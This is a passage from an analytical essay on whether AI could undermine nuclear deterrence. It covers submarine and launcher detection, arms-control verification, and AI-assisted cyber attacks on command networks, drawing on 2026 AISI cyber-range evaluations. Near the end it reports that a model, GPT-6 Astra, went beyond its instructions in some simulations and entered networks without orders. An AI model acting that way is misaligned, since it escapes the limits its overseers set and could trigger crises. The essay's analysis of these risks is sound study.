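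Horowitz suggests a more modest model, the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Under a similar agreement on autonomous systems, the two militaries could keep all their weapons but would have a forum for sharing information about where they deploy these systems, so that a malfunction would be less likely to look like an attack.

### Why the leader may not want a treaty

Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead, AsiaOne reports. A few days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

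The leader would lose more than its rival under an equal limit on AI, because it would have to give up its advantage. The leader might prefer a treaty that preserved its lead, but its rival would then have to accept permanent inferiority. China rejects nuclear limits for much the same reason. In principle, the United States and China could trade a limit on American AI for a limit on Chinese warheads, but each would be giving up what it regards as protection against the other.

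Any such treaty would also be hard to verify. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. A country that leads in AI would have more secrets to lose. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, perhaps by running it on distinct hardware, and leaves civilian AI alone. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets. But software for analysing civilian satellite pictures may also be good at finding missile trucks, which would be a problem for nuclear stability.

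Some participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops thought it would be easier to monitor the equipment that AI depends on. They suggested monitoring the sensors needed to track nuclear forces, or the few factories that make advanced chips, though many others were sceptical about the factories. A rival could check a promise not to fill the ocean with sensors, but not a promise to stop getting better at analysing existing data.

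The leading state does benefit from restraint, since a rival responding to a false alarm could destroy the leader's cities. A government that expects its AI lead to make it invulnerable within a few years may see that risk as temporary, but its rivals would have the most reason to be afraid during those years.

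## Can AI find hidden submarines and mobile launchers?

A rival's fear of being disarmed would be justified only if the leading state could find weapons that survive by staying hidden. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) singles out tracking missile submarines and mobile launchers as an especially destabilising use of AI.

AI could help a searcher get more out of the data that existing sensors collect. That might take little more than new software, and rivals might never notice. AI could also help to design and run new kinds of sensor, but a state would then have to build, deploy and maintain them, often where its rival could see. The difference matters most for submarines, because most of the ocean has few sensors.

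### Why seawater hides submarines

Seawater is almost opaque to radio waves, so radar can't detect a submerged submarine directly. Sound travels much further underwater than light, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without giving the listener away, but it reveals the direction of the noise much better than the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the echo, and can move off.

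Submarines are getting harder to hear because they are becoming quieter and shipping is making the sea noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that background noise in the Barents Sea has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in intensity. Warmer seas may also help submarines hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) concludes that climate change is shortening the range of underwater detection in most of the areas it covers.

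Navies have therefore looked for other traces that a submarine leaves.

| Method | What it picks up | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Noise from machinery and propellers | Quiet submarines and noisy seas |
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull | Gives away the searcher; coatings absorb some of the sound |
| Magnetic sensors | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field | Works at about a kilometre |
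| Satellite radar | Traces of the wake at the surface | Very weak if the submarine is slow and deep or the wind is strong |
| Lasers | Light reflected from the hull, or disturbed water | Cloud, and depths beyond about 200 metres |

The laser's depth limit comes from *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS that also mentions projections of 500 metres. The primer notes that lasers and magnetic sensors don't depend on noise, so they might find even the quietest submarine. But they have to be close to it or have a clear view.

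A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that works *r* times as far away has to be *r*³ times as sensitive. Some people claim new quantum magnetometers could detect a missile submarine at 6 kilometres instead of 1, which would require 216 times the sensitivity. A range of 20 kilometres would require 8,000 times. Stefanick adds that a sensor this sensitive would be very easy to fool with decoys that imitated the signal.

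Satellite radar has attracted interest since the 1970s because it works at night and through cloud. Chinese researchers found in simulations that radar could detect a submarine's wake in favourable conditions, but that the chance of detection fell dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep. Missile submarines on patrol can be both, and Stefanick knows of no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect them without also producing a great many false alarms.

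### Combining weak signals

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says AI could most plausibly help by combining faint evidence from thousands of sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and picking out patterns that people would miss.

Suppose a patch of sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a submarine, and each of three sensors is 20 times as likely to give a signal when a submarine is there as when none is. A signal from one sensor raises the chance to only 0.2 per cent. Signals from two raise it to about 4 per cent, and signals from all three raise it to about 44 per cent, which would justify sending an aircraft to look.

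This works only if the sensors' errors are independent. A storm can disturb several kinds of sensor at once, and a good decoy is designed to fool several at once. The calculation also assumes that three sensors cover that patch of sea.

Experts disagree about how much AI could help find submarines by analysing sensor data. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argues in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters already have plenty of good sensors but collect more messy data than people can sort through. If so, AI could help a great deal without any new equipment. Sanchez (2026) expects much less. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, he considers quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and then only gradually. He thinks a serious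 threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

Both could be right if they are about different tasks. Navies mostly hunt submarines to protect ships or to watch a particular stretch of water. They already have sensors there, and finding some of the submarines is useful. A disarming strike requires finding all of them, including those far from any sensor.

False alarms also limit detection. A sensor network covering a large area may classify a million signals an hour as submarine or noise. If it mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 100,000 signals, it will produce 240 false contacts a day, when there may be only five real submarines in the area. Tracking software joins successive contacts into routes, and false contacts can form routes that look as plausible as real ones. Making the system less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it then misses more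 submarines.

A better algorithm can ease this trade-off by telling noise from submarines more accurately. But Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracking system can lose its targets when false alarms become too dense for it, even with unlimited computing power. Published submarine-detection systems that use neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, still perform worse as the signal fades into the background, and even a superintelligence could not recover a signal that never reached a sensor.

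### The case for a transparent ocean

David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, has made one of the boldest published forecasts. He expects quantum magnetometers to become sensitive enough for swarms of uncrewed aircraft and boats carrying them to detect, in theory, a steel hull tens of kilometres away. He also suggests using undersea internet cables as microphones. Pressure waves from a passing submarine would slightly strain the optical fibres, and instruments could measure the change. According to Asia Times, Stupples thinks such developments could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies.

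The cables already cross the oceans, so if they worked as sensors, a state might gain a large listening network without laying one. But Stupples claims only that this is possible in principle, and a quiet submarine moving at a few kilometres an hour produces a very weak signal. Cable routes are also publicly known, so a submarine could patrol far from them.

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that thousands of uncrewed vessels, coordinated by AI, could eventually find missile submarines and follow them on patrol. This would avoid the problem of limited sensor range by bringing the sensors to the submarines.

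Stefanick estimates that it would take more than 100,000 small underwater vehicles to keep following a submarine. No small vehicle could follow one for months on its own batteries, so each would have to hand over to another before it ran out of power. Nobody knows in advance where the submarine will be then, so a replacement must always be within signalling range. The estimate assumes that vehicles can signal to each other over 10 kilometres and that the submarine can go anywhere in 10 million square kilometres. That requires one vehicle for every 100 square kilometres, plus more in transit or under repair. But a signal that carried 10 kilometres would be loud enough for the submarine to hear. If the vehicles had to keep their signals within one kilometre, the same calculation would give 10 million vehicles.

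If AI made hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale forecasts, a rich state might consider buying 100,000 vehicles for what 10,000 cost now. But cheaper vehicles would still have trouble communicating without being heard, and a fleet that size would be impossible to hide.

Some of the most dramatic claims about detection come from China. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly with official approval, have described a system that would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Kaushal and his co-author Edward Black reply that this would require many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data about what each submarine sounds like. The Guardian said that the announcements about new detection technology in 2025 were largely speculative and came mostly from China. China has an interest in persuading Australia that the submarines Australia plans to buy from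 its allies will be easy to find.

China is also investing heavily in undersea warfare. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, told a congressional commission that the country is partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes plans for a five-layer network that would track submarines in real time across several seas. According to the Hoover Institution, American submarines are still quite good at evading detection, though Chinese methods are improving.

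CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* accepts that quantum sensors can detect things that ordinary sensors miss, but says most prototypes are too fragile for combat. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* argues that they will not make missile submarines vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence, and notes that people have predicted transparent oceans before. Those predictions were wrong, though that doesn't prove the latest one is. Stupples's comparison with radar supports his case less than it seems to, because air forces found ways around radar.

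### How long it takes to search an ocean

Stefanick also calculates how long attack submarines would take to find missile submarines already at sea. He imagines five missile submarines, each in its own patrol area of 600,000 square kilometres, with two attack submarines searching each area. He makes the search much easier than it would really be by assuming that the attack submarines know the boundaries of each area, face no interference, and detect any submarine within 10 kilometres with no false alarms.

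At a quiet 10 kilometres an hour, the two hunters would need about 63 days to cover an area once. If the missile submarine stayed still, they would be certain to find it in that time. But it moves, and may slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance that they have found it after *t* days is then

1 − e^(−t/63).

The chance of finding each of the five reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days. The chance of finding all five by then is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. After 60 days it is only about 10 per cent.

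By this formula, if better AI analysis doubled the detection range, the search time would halve to about 90 days. To have the same 77 per cent chance within a week, the searching force would need a detection range of about 260 kilometres instead of 10, or about 260 attack submarines instead of 10. The United States has around 50. Even then, the force would have to keep following the first missile submarine it found until it had found the last.

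The country that owns the missile submarines would also be searching for the hunters. If it detects each hunter at three times the rate at which that hunter finds its target, the hunter has only a one in four chance of finding the target before being detected. Russia and China can improve their odds by keeping their missile submarines close to home, in waters that their own aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can cover. American missile submarines instead hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, where a search would take about ten times as long.

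Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond, for two main reasons. Detection and tracking involve so many uncertain steps that a defender can always disrupt some of them. New sensors and underwater drones are also easier to use near home, to protect missile submarines, than near a distant enemy's coast, to hunt them.

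The second reason depends on the United States, Russia and China improving their technology roughly in parallel. That is a fair assumption about ordinary military competition, but the argument for a strategic monopoly is based on one country gaining a large AI lead. Its rivals might then lack equally good sensors to guard their home waters. They would still have the advantage of geography, and the limits on tracking would still apply to the leader. Stefanick's forecast is therefore strongest for American submarines and weaker for those of a country that has fallen far behind.

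### How the United States followed Soviet submarines

The United States once had a large advantage of this kind. David Jeremiah, who had commanded its Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that during the Cold War an American attack submarine followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. "We could do a body count and know exactly where they were", he said. He believed that the United States could have seriously damaged the Soviet force at very short notice.

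Finding Soviet submarines was much easier than in Stefanick's example because the Americans could start following them when they left port instead of searching the open ocean. Soviet submarines were also noisy, and many had to pass through narrow stretches of water, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the Atlantic. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, almost twice as many as it has today.

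Long and Green's research suggests that Moscow was slow to respond, but the American advantage eventually shrank. The Soviet navy began to keep its missile submarines in protected waters near home, and its later submarines were much quieter. By the end of the Cold War, its Akula-class attack submarines were about as hard to detect as the main American class. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the same acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

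This history supports both sides of the argument about AI. The United States held its advantage for much of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, which would have been long enough for a state that wanted to use it. A government that relied on its submarines could have been vulnerable without knowing how vulnerable it was. But the United States had this advantage because Soviet submarines were loud and had few routes to the open sea, not because it had found a general way to detect submarines underwater.

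As Cote (2019) argues, the survivability of missile submarines depends on whose they are, who is looking for them and what technology each side has. China's are probably easier to find than America's. Even so, a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that China's submarines were not loud enough for the US Navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. Britain's are hard to find, but only one is always on patrol, so an attacker with the right method would need to succeed only once.

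### Following missile trucks

Satellites can photograph a truck on a road, so AI seems much more likely to help find mobile launchers than submarines. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China also displays its launchers in parades, which provides plenty of images for training an AI system. Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrison in peacetime, so finding them becomes difficult when they move onto the roads in a crisis.

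How hard it is to find a launcher again depends mostly on how long it has been out of sight. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour and unseen for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position. If *v* is its speed and *t* the time since anyone saw it, the largest area it could be in is

A = π(vt)².

That gives about 1,960 square kilometres after 30 minutes and about 55 after five. The table shows how quickly the area changes.

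| Time unseen | Area at 50 km/h (sq km) | Area at 70 km/h (sq km) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 70,700 | 138,500 |
| 30 minutes | 1,960 | 3,850 |
| 5 minutes | 55 | 107 |
| 1 minute | 2.2 | 4.3 |

These are upper limits, because trucks follow roads, which bend. In a region with 200 metres of road per square kilometre, there are about 390 kilometres of road to search after 30 minutes and about 11 kilometres after five minutes.

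Because the area to be searched depends on the square of the time between pictures, doubling the number of satellites can roughly halve that time and reduce the area to a quarter. With enough satellites, an AI system could watch a launcher leave its garrison and follow it from picture to picture, without having to recognise it afresh each time. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could locate most launchers this way even after they had dispersed. Satellite coverage is still some way from continuous. Stefanick says that different types of satellite together can revisit most parts of the ocean every few hours or somewhat more often, and expects the intervals to shrink.

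A missile fired from another continent takes up to half an hour to arrive, and a mobile launcher can keep moving during that time. If the attacker's last picture is five minutes old when it fires and the missile takes 25 minutes, the launcher has had 30 minutes to move, and the area it could be in is back to 1,960 square kilometres. If the picture were brand new, the area would still be about 1,360. Faster image analysis can't reduce it any further, but firing from closer or correcting the missile's aim in flight could. So better AI and more satellites help a great deal at first, and then the weapon's travel time becomes the main obstacle.

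Once a satellite has lost track of a launcher, finding it again depends on recognising it among other vehicles. Suppose that 100 launchers are on the road among 100,000 other vehicles of about the same size. A system that recognises 99 per cent of launchers and mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher will report 99 real launchers and 100 false ones. If it mistakes only one in 100,000, it will report just one false launcher. AI could plausibly make this improvement, because it can be trained on many pictures of ordinary trucks. But it would still miss one launcher, and the other side would change the traffic to make launchers harder to identify.

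### Decoys, tunnels and what they cost

Thomas MacDonald includes netting and decoys among the countermeasures in a study that Lalwani cites in the 80,000 Hours interview. A country can also move launchers in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud, although radar satellites can see in both conditions.

Tunnels and netting work because they interrupt the series of images used to track a launcher. If a launcher and four good decoys enter a tunnel together and leave separately, each vehicle has a one in five chance of being the launcher, as far as the attacker can tell. With four decoys for each launcher, a force of 100 launchers would present 500 targets, and the attacker would have to follow and destroy them all. Driving faster also helps, since going from 50 to 70 kilometres an hour nearly doubles the area to search, which cancels out much of the benefit of adding satellites.

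In a crisis, a country could attack the satellites. Destroying half of them would roughly double the time between pictures and quadruple the search area. But Lalwani notes that this would be extremely provocative, so a government would be unlikely to try it in peacetime. An attack might also be the clearest possible sign that the government expected a nuclear war.

Submarines can also use decoys. A simple one is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of the real submarine. Russia has designed an underwater drone called Surrogat to imitate a submarine. Its advertised range is about 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works. Decoys slow a search even when the hunter rules them out. If a hunter meets a decoy after every ten hours of searching and needs ten hours to rule it out, the search takes twice as long. States can also damage sensors. In 2021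 someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network, and the press report that Stefanick cites called it a mystery.

| Countermeasure | Cost to the side that is hiding | Cost to the side that is searching |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter submarines | Expensive design and constant maintenance, for smaller and smaller gains | Shorter detection ranges and longer searches |
| Protected waters | Ships, aircraft and attack submarines have to stand guard | Hunters are in danger and unavailable for other missions |
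| Decoys | They have to sound, look and behave like the real weapon | Every convincing decoy needs tracking or destroying |
| Netting and tunnels | Construction, and entrances that satellites can watch | Launchers have to be found again each time |
| Attacks on sensors | A risk of starting or widening a war | Sensors need guarding and replacing |

On land, the side hiding its launchers usually spends less than the side hunting them. A fake truck costs less than the satellites, computers and warhead needed to deal with it. This does not hold for decoys that have to fool a much more capable AI. Tunnels are the safer choice against such an AI.

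At sea, the burden falls more evenly on the hunter and the hunted. Guarding home waters occupies a large part of the Russian and Chinese navies, so Stefanick expects both countries to replace ships with cheaper mines, drones and seabed sensors. But if the United States used ten of its 50 attack submarines to search for five Chinese missile submarines, those ten could not defend Taiwan or protect US aircraft carriers. This makes a wartime hunt for China's missile submarines unattractive unless Washington has already decided that destroying them matters more than winning the conventional war.

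### Why silos depend on early launch

None of this helps a missile in a silo, because the silo's location is known, and more accurate missiles have made its concrete less protective. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 suggested that, on generous assumptions, one new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. That leaves launch on warning as the main protection.

A country can still hide which silos are in use. If only about a third of the silos in China's new fields hold missiles, an attacker that couldn't tell which ones would need about three times as many warheads to target them all. AI might reduce this advantage by helping to identify the silos that crews visit most often, but it could not show what is inside a silo that had been closed for months.

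### What would change experts' minds

A navy could convincingly demonstrate that it can track submarines by following a quiet missile submarine at patrol depth and speed for several weeks at a time, in different seasons and with decoys in the water. It would also have to report its false alarms. Laboratory results with a new magnetometer, or a single detection in calm weather, would be much weaker evidence because they wouldn't show that the navy could find a whole fleet and keep track of it. For mobile launchers, a convincing exercise would have satellites follow every truck from its garrison, through tunnels and among decoys, for as long as a crisis might last.

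Large new sensor networks would be another sign. Stefanick argues that any serious attempt to watch the oceans this way would be highly visible, so its targets would have time to prepare. The same is true of the satellites needed to see every road in a country every few minutes. If nobody had started building an ocean network by the early 2030s, Stupples's forecast of a transparent ocean by the mid-2030s would look very doubtful.

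Governments know things that outside experts don't, so what they buy is also evidence of whether submarines can stay hidden. The American navy's new missile submarine has been its top shipbuilding priority since 2013, and Russia and China are replacing or improving theirs. None of the three would have much reason to do this if it expected submarines to become easy to find. If the United States started escorting its missile submarines, or Britain began putting nuclear weapons back on land, that would suggest they had learned of a threat to their submarines. But these programmes take decades and have powerful supporters, so governments might continue them for some time after the evidence changed.

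All of these signs reveal new sensors more readily than they reveal better analysis of existing data. The best protection against a hidden breakthrough in analysis is the lack of data. Analysis can find every submarine only if each one has left a trace in the data, and most of the open ocean has too few sensors to record one.

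## Can a retaliation order be blocked?

Even a hidden submarine can retaliate only if its crew receives an order to fire or has permission to act without one, and the same is true of missiles in silos and on trucks. An attacker that could block the order would therefore not need to find every weapon, at least until its rival repaired the damage.

### From warning to order

As Shanahan explains, American doctrine separates the president's authority over nuclear operations from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the means of exercising that authority, including people and procedures as well as equipment. Much of the work, such as maintaining the weapons and updating plans, happens in peacetime. During an attack, satellites would look for the heat of missile launches and radars would track the incoming missiles. The president would then consult advisers and decide how to respond,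 and communications networks would carry any order to the forces.

Lalwani says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the American network consists of more than 150 separate systems. Governments protect such networks by keeping several of each part and putting the most important parts where they are hard to attack. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Command aircraft are hard to track from far away because the Earth's curvature limits radar range. Nuclear powers have also put hundreds or thousands of satellites into orbit.

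Having several routes for an order helps because only one of them has to work. Suppose there are five routes to a weapon and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each independently. Its chance of blocking all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If three of the routes run on the same software and fail together, the chance rises to 0.9³, or 73 per cent. This is why states use different frequencies and software for different links, and sometimes avoid digital technology.

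Winter-Levy thinks AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts, command aircraft and early-warning satellites. AI would help little against the deepest bunkers, because an attacker may already know where they are and still be unable to destroy them.

### What a delay would achieve

Blocking an order for a few hours is much easier than blocking it permanently. Suppose an attack cuts all five routes, and each takes ten hours on average to restore. If the repairs are independent and each unfinished repair has the same chance of being completed in any given hour, the first route will be working again after about two hours on average. How much that delay helps the attacker depends on which weapon the order would launch.

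| Weapon | Effect of a two-hour delay |
|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Incoming warheads probably destroy it before the order arrives |
| Mobile launcher | The attacker has two more hours to search, while the launcher keeps moving and hiding |
| Bomber | It can take off on warning and wait in the air, but only while its fuel lasts |
| Submarine at sea | Very little, since the crew can stay hidden for weeks |

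Winter-Levy describes cyber operations as a way to gain time for the rest of a disarming strike. The delay helps the attacker only to the extent that it can find and destroy surviving weapons in that time. If a first wave left a rival with 100 warheads and the attacker destroyed none of them during the delay, all 100 would still be available once communications were restored. In Stefanick's example, two attack submarines searching for one missile submarine would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it in two hours.

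A delay matters most when the rival is already short of time. An extra ten minutes of confusion in Moscow would greatly widen the narrow American margin that Blair and Chen described, but only against weapons that Russia would lose if it did not launch them early.

### Why cyber operations are the likeliest route

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's command system, and also the hardest to assess. An intruder can enter a computer network without getting through 700 metres of rock. A state can also prepare a cyber operation without filling an ocean with sensors or putting interceptors into orbit, so its rival may see no sign that one is coming. Nuclear networks probably already have some vulnerabilities, and AI could find them sooner than people would.

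Modernisation could add new vulnerabilities. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is updating its NC3 and that its early-warning systems are already partly automated. Newer equipment usually contains more software, which is easier to update but gives an intruder more to attack. Shanahan adds that many ordinary military networks feed, or could feed, information into the nuclear ones, and that the line between them is even less clear in some other nuclear states. A government could protect its core systems well and still receive false or incomplete information from outside them.

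States may also put AI into the command system. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to do so directly. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, such as intelligence analysis and decision support. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former State Department official Chris McGuire argues that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) because it will greatly improve early warning. His condition is that only the president can order a launch.

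Better warning would make a rival harder to surprise. But one of Shanahan's main worries is that an enemy could manipulate one AI model and cause errors that spread to the systems relying on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold regular independent reviews of such risks, but admits that reviewers may no longer be able to assume they can test the technology adequately.

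### What the tests of 2026 found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to complete a simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports better results for the same model a month later. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a much harder test, whose results AISI published on 1 December.

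| Reported | Model | Simulated target | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended company network | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | The same network | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened company network | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | The same hardened network | Every completed run |

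AISI spent five months building and securing the hardened network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had not planted any route into the network for the models to find. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve the results.

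OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety rules. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This is a company's judgement of its own product, but AISI's results a few months later are consistent with it. The claim assumes the model already has the right tools and access, which are much of what an attacker on a military network would have to obtain for itself.

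### Why a test range is not a nuclear network

AISI turned off the models' safeguards for the December test. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for and responding to intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

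The gap is wider for nuclear command. AISI says its ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. If a military network isn't connected to the internet, gaining access may be most of the difficulty. Such a network may also use specialised or very old equipment that a model has rarely encountered. A model on a range can make mistakes, try again and finish at any time, but an attacker trying to stop retaliation would need many separate operations to take effect at the same moment.

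A secret network can still be vulnerable. In 2026 American intelligence agencies and Anthropic used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified government systems, and it found some. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An unnamed official cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026) was more cautious, saying that the model found certain flaws within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

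The two statements differ on the point that matters most here, and "classified systems" covers far more than nuclear command. The agencies were also cooperating, so the model presumably had information and access that a foreign intruder would lack. Even so, the test is a good reason not to treat secrecy as proof of security. The company network case shows that AI can find routes nobody planned, and the classified test suggests that governments have overlooked some in their own systems.

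### Using the same tools for defence

The agencies were looking for those flaws to fix them. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has been adding AI to NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear operations are not its main priority for AI. Evidence from ordinary networks suggests this can help. AISI used frontier models on a test version of its research platform for two weeks, and found and fixed several real problems. Two British pilot schemes helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

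A count of repairs doesn't show how many flaws remain. If a network has 100 flaws and its owner fixes 90, an intruder may need to find only one of the remaining ten. The NCSC warns that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

A strategic monopoly would depend on how the leader's AI compares with its rival's. The United States can test its own networks with the same models it would use to attack another country's. A country several years behind could not, so it might not know which weaknesses the leader's models could find. It could respond by using simpler equipment with fewer connections, as Fearon suggests when he writes about isolating nuclear networks. That would make its system slower and less convenient, but would leave the leader's AI with less to attack.

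### The risk of discovery and the lack of a rehearsal

To disable a command system at a chosen moment, an attacker would probably have to get into it beforehand and stay there. Winter-Levy points out that this gives the defender time to discover the intrusion. Suppose the attacker needs to remain hidden in ten systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it on any given day. The chance that all ten intrusions stay hidden for 180 days is

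0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17.

If AI let the attacker prepare in 18 days instead, the chance would be about 0.84, so speed is one of the main advantages AI could offer. But the attacker would still have to choose when to start, and a political crisis that made an attack more likely would also make the defenders more alert.

A government that found foreign software in its nuclear networks might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The intruder might only have been spying, or might have meant to enter a conventional military network connected to the nuclear one, but the defender could not easily tell. An AI agent might even have gone beyond its instructions, as AISI found GPT-6 Astra doing in some simulations, and entered the network without orders from its government. The obvious response would be to put forces on alert, send submarines to sea and move missile trucks out of their garrisons. Dispersed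 forces are harder to destroy, so an intrusion meant to prepare for a disarming strike would have made that strike more difficult.

The attacker also can't rehearse on the real system, because an attempt could look like the beginning of a war. It would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded network. Even a network's designers can be wrong about what they have built. AISI designed its own test range, but a mistake in the set-up gave the models an easier starting position than it had intended. That mistake made the attack easier, but an attacker's copy could just as well lack a backup link that the real network has.

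A superintelligence would make fewer reasoning errors, but it could still miss a radio that its rival had never switched on. A leader deciding whether to attack would have to rely on an operation that had worked every time in simulation but had never been tried against its real target.

### Retaliation after leaders are lost

Some states have arranged to retaliate even if an attack kills their leaders or cuts them off. The Soviet Union deployed the best-known system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. Accounts differ on how automatic it is. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that its designers meant it to retaliate automatically if it determined that the leadership had been destroyed. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed launch authority to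 a lower-level official operating it, who still had to decide whether to launch.

If Perimeter leaves the final decision to a person, that person might hesitate or refuse to fire. A machine wouldn't, but it could mistake a malfunction for an attack. In either case, cutting off Russia's leadership could help bring about retaliation instead of preventing it. An attacker that struck Russia with nuclear weapons and silenced Moscow would create the conditions Perimeter is designed to detect. A cyber operation without nuclear explosions presumably wouldn't create them, but it would also leave Russia's weapons intact. Outsiders can't check how Russia operates Perimeter today, so a cautious attacker would have to assume that it works.

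Schwartz and Horowitz regard Perimeter as defensive, unlike the automated threats in their survey experiment. They note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American equivalent. ChinaTalk takes the opposite view in the introduction to its interview, saying that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. The larger American submarine force gives Washington more time to re-establish command after an attack.

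Under the British procedure Lalwani describes, a submarine commander who has lost contact with Britain has to assess whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If the commander decides it has, the crew open a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. An attacker can't block that instruction because it is already on board.

The prime minister's letter may give a different order, so retaliation is not guaranteed. But an attacker that destroyed London would not know what the letter said, and would risk retaliation with about 40 warheads. Another weakness is that a commander could mistake a long communications failure for the country's destruction.

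### Launch on warning and the false alarm of 1983

Silo-based missiles are the most vulnerable to a delayed order, because launch on warning protects them only if they launch before the attack arrives. Suppose that detecting and confirming an attack takes five minutes, and sending the order and launching takes another five. If the attacking missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the leader has 20 minutes to decide. If missiles from a nearby submarine arrive in 12 minutes, the leader has two. Ten minutes of disruption would leave the leader 10 minutes to decide in the first case and no time in the second.

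Under a launch-on-warning policy, silo-based missiles depend on communications rather than hardened silos to survive an attack. AI-assisted cyber operations might undo much of this protection if they could disrupt an early-warning system for even 15 minutes. The argument that AI could block retaliation by disrupting command systems is strongest for these missiles.

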